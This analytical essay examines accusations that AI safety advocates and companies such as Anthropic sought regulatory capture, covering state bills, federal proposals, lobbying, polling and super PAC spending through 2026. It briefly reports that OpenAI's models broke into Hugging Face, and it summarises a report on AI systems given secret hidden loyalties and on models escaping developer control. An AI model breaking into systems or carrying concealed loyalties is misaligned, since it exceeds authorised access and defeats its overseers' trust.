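Seventeen interviews can't show how often any of this changes a law. The study records what informed people believed was happening, and some of them may have held the same views about industry before they looked at AI. It is still useful because the experts described ways of gaining influence that don't depend on wanting strict rules. Agenda-setting could mean frightening senators about extinction, as Ng said, or about China so that they don't regulate AI. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside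 government, independent funding for research, and stronger disclosure and ethics rules. Some of these measures would also reduce the dependence on donors that Politico had described.

Jack Clark of Anthropic shares this worry. In a passage quoted by the blogger Tim Boucher, Clark expects companies to carry out "mass regulatory capture" unless governments quickly develop their own abilities, and he argues for a public alternative to private AI.

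### The quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Clark became the target. In a speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that with AI the shapes are real creatures. He wrote that nobody could fully explain or predict what was going on inside these systems, and that this frightened him.

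Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups, and later accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states. Clark answered that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and persuaded it that a federal standard was important.

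Amodei published a longer reply on 21 October. He listed areas where Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration and mentioned the company's contract with the Defense Department. In response to the charge of regulatory capture, he argued that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said Anthropic would be foolish to harm start-ups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

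The argument about customers is only half convincing. A company could be generous to start-ups that build products on its model, such as a legal assistant that runs on Claude, and still want to block start-ups that train competing models. The argument about SB 53 is better, even though he overstated the exemption, because the law mostly requires developers to publish information, which does little to keep anyone out of the market.

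Sacks was wrong to blame Anthropic for the state laws. States considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, children and hiring. SB 53 came from Wiener, who had started on SB 1047 without Anthropic's support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, a few days before the legislature passed it. Clark's speech is also at least as consistent with real fear as with a plan to frighten lawmakers.

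### The leaked draft

A year later, on 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that gave Anthropic's critics much better material. The company had been showing the draft to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the companies, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

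The angriest people were safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, described several features that would have helped Anthropic:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have required licences for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
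- The Commerce Department would have had to go to court to stop a model, and the judge would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.
- The judge would have had to consider the harm that a blocking order did to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the draft didn't mention the harm of letting the model go ahead.
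- State laws such as SB 53 would have lost their force, and neither state legislatures nor state courts could have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional staff had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This didn't satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is telling lawmakers what it would settle for.

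This is the clearest evidence of attempted capture in Anthropic's record, and it is the kind of capture Wei's experts feared. The draft would have protected Anthropic from the government more than from its competitors. That was understandable, because the administration had forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 in June without any published standard. A judge who doesn't defer to officials is also a check on central power, so people who had spent three years warning that safety rules would put AI under state control could have found much to like in the draft.

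### Amodei's plan of November 2026

By then, Amodei had begun to ask for more. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and mentioned that people had accused him of regulatory capture for advocating regulation. He proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and admitted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

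Agreements between AI developers to slow down would be difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back. Such an agreement among an industry's leading firms is close to the textbook definition of a cartel, and a critic who knew nothing else about Amodei would be right to look at it closely. He also wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To an engineer frightened of AI, that makes the plan practical, since nobody will slow down if it means falling behind competitors. Keeping that advantage would also appeal to someone who supported safety rules for profit.

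In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself at all, which is a fair question even if Amodei is sincere.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block training or release.

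The plan reversed some of the October draft. Amodei now wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. Either the company had listened to its critics or it had found the draft too embarrassing to defend, and outsiders can't tell which.

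Sacks again called the plan "regulatory capture." His post, quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), made the usual economic argument: big laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but those costs would be unworkable for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses were building. This objection depends on the law's threshold. Amodei was writing about frontier companies, and a law limited to them wouldn't affect an insurer that adapts a small model to read claims. Sacks's case is stronger if the threshold later falls, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

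An analysis of fixed costs also leaves out the most unusual part of the plan, the waiting period. If one company is four months ahead of the next and only the leader has to wait three months, its lead shrinks to one month. If every company at the frontier has to wait three months, the lead stays at four months, and a newcomer that reaches the frontier has to wait too. A waiting period can therefore help competitors catch up or keep them behind, depending on whom it covers, which makes it more relevant than the paperwork to any suspicion that Amodei sought regulatory capture.

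As an alternative, Sacks had said in September that the companies should slow down by themselves if they were worried, and that product liability should keep them careful, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fears were becoming "a panic". Liability has the advantage that no official decides who may build a model. But companies pay only after the damage, and they can't pay for a catastrophe larger than their own value. Amodei wanted both regulation and liability.

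Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, remarked that Amodei was once more asking the government to impose his own proposals on the whole industry, and found little enthusiasm for them outside Anthropic. But other leading companies were asking for something similar. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Hassabis supported a global agreement to keep humans in control.

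In 2024 most of the leading companies opposed a modest safety bill. By the end of 2026 their heads were jointly asking for stricter rules, which fits Andreessen's model. But by then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest unreleased models could no longer be released safely. The request for rules therefore doesn't show whether the companies' heads were frightened or protecting their market.

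### How could anyone tell capture from sincere support?

Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, well before Anthropic existed. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the worry for commercial reasons. But we can infer little from this about the rules they later favored, because a sincere person can still prefer rules that happen to suit his company.

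The design of the rule is more informative, because support for a law is hard to explain as capture when the law burdens the supporter more than its rivals. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 partly passes this test, since the law's heavier duties applied to Anthropic but not to smaller developers. A waiting period that applied only to the leading company would be a much tougher test, as would a licensing board that excluded anyone with industry ties and published its standards for open-weight developers to challenge. If Anthropic or OpenAI opposed such changes while claiming to want strict rules, the suspicion of capture would be much stronger.

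A company's voluntary actions are also evidence of its motives. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a race this close. But the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. A sincere company might still choose the shorter wait, because waiting longer alone would give the lead to a less careful company, so the gap doesn't prove bad faith.

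Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, to $98.85. The rise may suggest that shareholders did not see the plan as a pure sacrifice, though the shares had been below $83 the week before and so were already swinging by more than 8 percent. It could also mean that investors thought a careful company less likely to cause a disaster.

Support from people with no AI product to sell counts for more than any of this. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor and another founder of modern AI research, backed SB 1047. Even if they received grants for safety work, both men could have made far more money by building AI than by warning about it.

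The best evidence would be in internal memos. A memo that compared what a proposed rule would cost Anthropic with what it would cost a start-up, and recommended the rule because of the difference, would come close to proving the charge. One that urged support despite a loss of market share would come close to disproving it. Congress may soon have a chance to ask for such documents. Democrats take over both chambers in January and are considering AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

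## How much did the accusations harm safety advocacy?

An accusation can hurt a movement by persuading people in power, or by making others less willing to fund it, work for it or use its name. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but their own explanations are a good place to start, because an argument that convinces them is usually one they can also use in public.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

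Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was the loss that safety advocates felt most. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made these objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. This "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.
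- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

In his veto message for SB 1047, Governor Newsom worried about holding back innovation, but he didn't say that the bill would concentrate power. His only mention of the state board it would have created was in his description of the bill. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Senator Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that he didn't deny in the message that the bill was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful systems.

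Newsom's first objection was nearly the opposite of the critics' argument. Howard and Thierer feared that rules for frontier models would eventually reach everybody's computer, whereas Newsom complained that the bill left out smaller models. Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, answered Newsom's message line by line. He pointed out that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

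The claim about consequences did reach Newsom, though. Twelve days before the veto, he said at a technology conference that he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open source. Representative Zoe Lofgren had made that case in August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She argued that small companies have advanced models only because bigger companies give them away, and that developers would stop doing this if they were liable for other people's misuse. She also objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable ones. In his veto message, Newsom relied heavily on this second argument and left out the first. He may have thought a demand for better evidence would be easier to defend than a prediction about open source.

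The bill also had fewer independent critics than it seemed to. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Nancy Pelosi based her opposition partly on statements by several members of Congress and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and OpenAI's letter then cited Pelosi and the other members. Li had founded a start-up that raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) noted, and Newsom chose her to help design whatever came next.

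Industry lobbying explains the veto at least as well as worry about central control. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's worst places to develop AI, and The Markup (2024) reported that more than 130 start-up founders had signed Y Combinator's letter against it. Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener, a16z (2024), opened with innovation, investment and America's lead in technology.

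### Would SB 1047 have sent founders to prison?

Some opponents made a much simpler argument, that the bill could put programmers in prison. The early text required developers to certify some facts about their models under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator warned in its letter that programmers might therefore be jailed just for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their work. That was false. As Brookings explained, a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating something they know to be untrue.

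a16z said that a developer who misrepresented a model's abilities could be jailed for perjury, which is roughly right if misrepresenting means lying. Wiener overstated his reply a little. "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison," he says in *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), but a developer who knowingly lied in a certification might have gone there.

Lawmakers removed the perjury penalty in August, so it wasn't in the bill Newsom vetoed, and he didn't mention it. The false claim about prison probably mattered earlier, when founders were deciding whether to sign letters. The founder of a small company has a much stronger reason to sign a letter about prison than one about world government. The state Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May with little public fuss. By July, Wiener told Fortune that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is".

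### Vance and the end of Biden's order

Republicans in Washington took up the accusation of regulatory capture more directly. J.D. Vance did so at a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024, four days before Trump picked him as his running mate. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he said he worried that concern about safety was justifying rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents". He said the executives who came to Congress to describe terrible dangers often ran companies that were already ahead.

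At the same hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt spoke of an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and large technology companies to crowd out competitors. Senator John Thune asked what a licensing system would do. Morgan Reed, who represented app developers, predicted an industry of "three, four, maybe five competitors".

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave the fullest version of the accusation three weeks later. In the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating the danger of their own products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding the new bureaucracy. The committee still approved several AI bills that day, but none became law before that Congress ended.

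These speeches are the best evidence that the accusations persuaded politicians, or at least gave them a useful argument. But the senators accused large companies and the Biden administration, and nobody in these exchanges mentioned Bostrom, Yudkowsky or a world government.

As vice president, Vance repeated the argument in Paris in February 2025, saying that officials should ask who benefits "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations" (*In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*). Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* also reports his fear of "massive players" using AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

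By then, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) that the order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Of the official explanations for the outcomes discussed here, this comes closest to naming central control as a reason.

The timing suggests that the accusations had little to do with the revocation of Biden's AI executive order. Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it. His complaint then was about censorship, and Andreessen's meetings in Washington were still months away. When Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, it was the 59th item on a list of Biden's actions, judging by Counsel Stack's numbering. New presidents often revoke their predecessor's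 orders, and Kamala Harris would probably have kept this one, so the 2024 election explains most of the outcome.

The accusations may have influenced the election, since Andreessen and Horowitz gave Biden's AI policy as one reason for backing Trump. But Trump's largest donor by far was Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million on the election and had supported SB 1047.

Competition with China was a separate argument against regulating AI. On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. The release made any rule that might slow American developers look much harder to justify. Cruz had raised both China and regulatory capture in the same speech, but the argument about China would have been just as effective without the accusations that safety advocates wanted power.

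### Fear of big companies also helped the advocates

The ban on state AI laws would have stopped states from adopting the kind of rules that Sacks called regulatory capture. Senators who voted 99–1 to remove the ban in July 2025 also worried about concentrated power, but they thought the ban would increase it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then withdrew from it. According to Reason, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Ed Markey, a Democrat, said Congress wouldn't sell out children and local communities for "Big Tech billionaires", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Maria Cantwell, another Democrat, talked about robocalls and deepfakes in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes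 AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup reported that Republican opponents of the moratorium also mentioned jobs and states' rights.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote count suggests. The head of a children's advocacy group told Brown and O'Brien of the Associated Press that the ban had seemed likely to survive just hours earlier, and Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Still, a senator's distrust of large technology companies can be a reason to oppose safety rules or to support them, and in July 2025 it helped the safety advocates.

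In December 2025, Trump tried again to limit state AI laws, by executive order. He argued in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) that fifty sets of state rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some of them, such as a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, might force models to give false answers. He also said that state laws sometimes regulated beyond state borders and that America was in a race with its adversaries. The order did not mention safety advocates or regulatory capture.

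The order also centralized power. It created a group of federal lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Its supporters could answer that a light national rule leaves decisions with developers rather than any government. But a company trying to shape that rule would have to persuade only one government, which is what people who fear regulatory capture usually warn about.

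### The same governor, a year later

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The accusations had become much louder by then. Sacks had said in May that safety advocates wanted global control, and Thiel was giving his lectures on the Antichrist that September. Companies had also spent millions on a last attempt to stop the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. The signing suggests that neither the accusations nor the lobbying was enough to defeat a safety bill.

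The main change was in the bill. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and the working group he set up, whose leaders included Li, recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. Its leaders described the approach as "trust but verify" in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) also gives the lack of a federal law as a reason for the state to act. KQED reported the compromise under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

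New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with wording from California's law, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). Her stated reason was that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She signed it about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

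The claim that safety advocates wanted centralized control doesn't seem to have changed what either governor did. The claim that their proposals would lead to it may have had an effect earlier, while lawmakers were writing the bills. SB 53 left out most of what open-source developers had hated in SB 1047 and kept the plan for a public computing cluster. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Howard's argument and how much to companies that simply wanted fewer duties, because Howard and the companies wanted many of the same changes. Someone who shares Howard's worries would also call the result an improvement rather than a harm.

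### Two scandals

The movement already had a bad reputation before the accusations. Sam Bankman-Fried had presented himself as an effective altruist who was getting rich to give the money away. When his crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, his Future Fund had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned, and some grantees had to find other funding or worried about having to repay their grants.

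In 2022 Bankman-Fried also provided most of the more than $10 million spent on a campaign to elect Carrick Flynn to Congress from Oregon. Flynn, who had worked on AI governance, lost badly. By the time anyone proposed licensing frontier models, people in Washington had good reason to be wary of wealthy donors with unusual ideas about the future.

The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 damaged safety advocacy in a different way. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave if the board didn't reinstate Sam Altman. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors with the clearest ties to effective altruism, lost their seats.

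Neither scandal was about a world government, and both would have hurt the movement even if Bostrom had never written about surveillance. But they also made the accusations about advocates' motives easier to believe. When Thiel said in 2024 that the Antichrist might present himself as an effective altruist, his audience could think of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had just gone to prison for fraud. It's therefore impossible to separate the damage done by the scandals from the damage done by the accusations.

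### Did the public believe it?

If the accusations had changed many people's minds, support for regulation should have fallen between 2023 and 2026. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about AI nearly every year since 2021, and Gallup and NBC News have asked related ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the NBC result. In California, the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, commissioned polling, as did the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill.

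| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2021 to 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | More concerned: 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 |
| Pew, 2024 | Do you worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
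| Center for AI Safety, 2024, Californians | Should companies have to test AI models for safety risks before release? | Yes 77% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 2024, Californians | Do you support a bill that creates a state agency to decide how AI models can be developed, with large fines for start-ups that disobey bureaucrats? | Support 28%, oppose 46% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, go faster 9% |
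| NBC News, March 2026 | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | Yes 57% |

(The questions are shortened, and the Chamber's original was even more loaded.)

Pew's figures show that concern about AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, then stayed almost level while the accusations multiplied. There is no sign that the public turned against safety rules. The accusations may still have had an effect, since concern might have kept rising without them.

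Support in the two California polls was 49 points lower when the question described a state agency, bureaucrats and fines than when it described safety tests. The Chamber also included warnings about companies and jobs leaving the state, so it isn't possible to tell which part lowered support. The poll does suggest that fear of central control could turn people against a bill if opponents persuaded most voters to see it that way.

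The accusations never took hold with the public, perhaps because voters weren't thinking about AI much. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. When voters care that little, organized groups have more room to influence the details of a law. The accusations may therefore have mattered more to a few hundred officials, donors and staff than to the public.

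### Subpoenas and a super PAC

OpenAI had its own suspicions about who was behind its critics, and in 2025 it subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits. Nathan Calvin worked on SB 53 for Encode, which had three employees. Calvin said, in an account Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #15*, that a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Among other things, OpenAI wanted his private communications about the bill.

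*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man arrived at Tyler Johnston's home with papers one evening in August. Johnston was then the only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

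Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that the company wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics. According to The Decoder, he also said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena is normal and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. It was reasonable to ask Encode who had paid for its involvement in the lawsuit, but much less reasonable to demand its correspondence about a state bill.

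OpenAI was looking for a hidden rival, a suspicion closer to the accusation of regulatory capture than to any accusation about world government. Its demands harmed the nonprofits, because a group with one or three employees can lose weeks responding, and people may stop talking to it if they think a company's lawyers could read their messages. But the demands didn't silence either group. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a new coding model, and Fortune (2026) quotes Calvin rejecting the company's defense.

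Leading the Future had far more money. It is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others started it in August 2025. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its best-known target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan.

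Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favored safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores said that "some of the most powerful people on the planet" had wanted to make an example of him.

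The result shouldn't be read as a verdict on safety rules, because Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, and he told both sets of AI donors that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir and the company's work for immigration authorities. Their funders apparently didn't expect a warning about centralized AI to sway Democrats in Manhattan.

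Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to show other politicians what happens to people who regulate AI without the industry's input. There is a little evidence that this worked. Before the vote, according to Gizmodo, Bores claimed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI. That is one candidate's account, and the leaders may have been responding to polls rather than to the spending.

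The race also made it hard for safety advocates to present their movement as a few worried researchers. Their groups had outspent Leading the Future and its allies on elections nationwide, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, and one of the leading AI companies was paying for part of the advertising.

### New names, and some missing money

Several institutions dropped the word "safety" in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". This is one of the few cases where a decision-maker gave a reason resembling the accusation about safety advocates' motives, although Lutnick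 was talking about officials and censorship.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the same month that Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The organization said it now worked with many donors besides Moskovitz and that people kept confusing it with other groups with "Open" in their names. Sacks's attack can't have caused the change, because a new name takes months to prepare, but years of earlier criticism might have made the old name easier to give up.

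People also distanced themselves from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in March 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was outdated. Critics found this evasive because she is married to Holden Karnofsky, who had helped set up Open Philanthropy. Her answer was at least a sign that the label was no longer much use.

The field as a whole continued to receive funding. The more political groups had more trouble raising money, and in spring 2025 the Center for AI Policy appealed for donations because it had almost run out. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, thought that large funders gave too much to research and too little to advocacy. The funders may have been wary of a group whose bill included prison terms, or they may have thought the group was ineffective, since the bill never found a sponsor.

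### Ngo's explanation

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered an explanation for this hostility in July 2024. He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members want. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, hiring people who share its concerns, and keeping research and model weights private. He stressed that he wasn't calling anyone selfish.

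He gave reasons why this community might seek power more than other advocacy groups do. Its members often choose actions by working backwards from the result they want, and power is useful for nearly any result. They feel that time is short and that the rest of the world won't act. They also focus on persuading a small elite.

Ngo then argued that societies defend themselves against people who seem to be gathering power. Outsiders can't easily check a stranger's motives, and people often invent good reasons for taking power, so it makes sense to look at who would end up stronger. He counted the accelerationist movement, criticism of billionaire donors and anger about unreleased models among these defenses. He expected the struggles to get worse as more people realized that control over AI was worth having. He advised working on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and designing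 ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power, and caring more about whether decision-makers were competent than whether they already worried about AI.

Ngo's argument fits what happened next fairly well. In 2025, Sacks built his case on donors, staff and access to government, all of which Ngo had listed. The argument also explains why denials didn't help much, since an advocate can truthfully say that she doesn't want power while her group is gaining it.

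But the definition is very broad. Almost any organization that wants to change a law raises money and hires people who agree with it, and Ngo accepted that nobody can get anything done without doing this. He didn't measure whether AI safety groups do this more than other groups. Environmental groups raise far more money and also try to place allies in government.

Another problem with the theory is that a reaction against power is hard to distinguish from a reaction against cost. SB 1047 would have given safety groups hardly any power, but it would have cost some companies money, and they fought it hard. Kovacevich doubts that Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted state laws. The group's creation could be read as a defense against a company gaining influence, or as investors protecting their investments.

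One reader suggested that safety advocates could instead become better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this would be uncooperative. The $19 million spent on Bores was roughly that strategy, and it ended in defeat and drew some bad publicity. A more serious difficulty is that a movement that patiently builds legitimacy may be too late if the danger is a few years away. Ngo replied that people would become worried on their own as AI improved, so advocates didn't need to control everything, and that thinking they did would lead them to try to control other people.

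### From licences to transparency, and to coups

Advocates had begun to change their approach by autumn 2024. Two weeks after the veto of SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, published an article in TIME with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill. They disagreed about how dangerous AI was, but both wanted companies to disclose what their models could do, publish their safety plans and protect whistleblowers. SB 53 included much of this a year later.

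Transparency appealed to people on both sides because it gives officials little to control. It also addresses part of Howard's complaint, since the public learns some of what insiders know. Advocates gave up a lot for it, because a published plan doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model. The veto is enough to explain the change, since advocates had just lost with a stronger bill and needed one that a governor would sign.

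The research on concentrated power is more likely to be a response to the argument itself. In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, considered whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading AI efforts into a single project. Some people who worried about safety had favored a merger because it would end the race between companies. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that it would be a bad idea, largely because it would concentrate too much power.

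Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden went further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, that protection disappears. The report describes three dangers:

- A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that everybody believes is neutral, and it might stay hidden while the system spread through the army and the government.
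- A few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that nobody has them alone. It also recommends that governments make similar rules for their own use of AI. These proposals are much closer to Howard's fears than to a plan for a singleton, though Howard would probably object that the checks still depend on insiders who control the weights.

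The critics do not deserve all the credit. O'Keefe had written about sharing the profits of advanced AI before anyone proposed licences, and Bostrom had worried in 2005 about a small group seizing power. But the 2025 report treats the people running AI companies and governments as the threat, a change of emphasis for a field that had mostly worried about AI systems escaping human control.

### Back to stronger rules in 2026

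The period of modest requests had ended by 28 July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort. They wanted tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the development of AI by AI. This was close to the global AI governance that Sacks had complained about a year earlier, and the fear of being called power-hungry hadn't stopped the signatories from asking for it.

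The employees who signed the letter had some protection from the accusation. An employee who asks for a slower pace may be giving up money, and more than a thousand people from competing companies are unlikely to share a secret plan. But they also work for the firms that critics expected to benefit from regulation. The letter supports Ngo's prediction that people would start worrying without anyone recruiting them, since many of the signatories were watching AI systems take over parts of their work.

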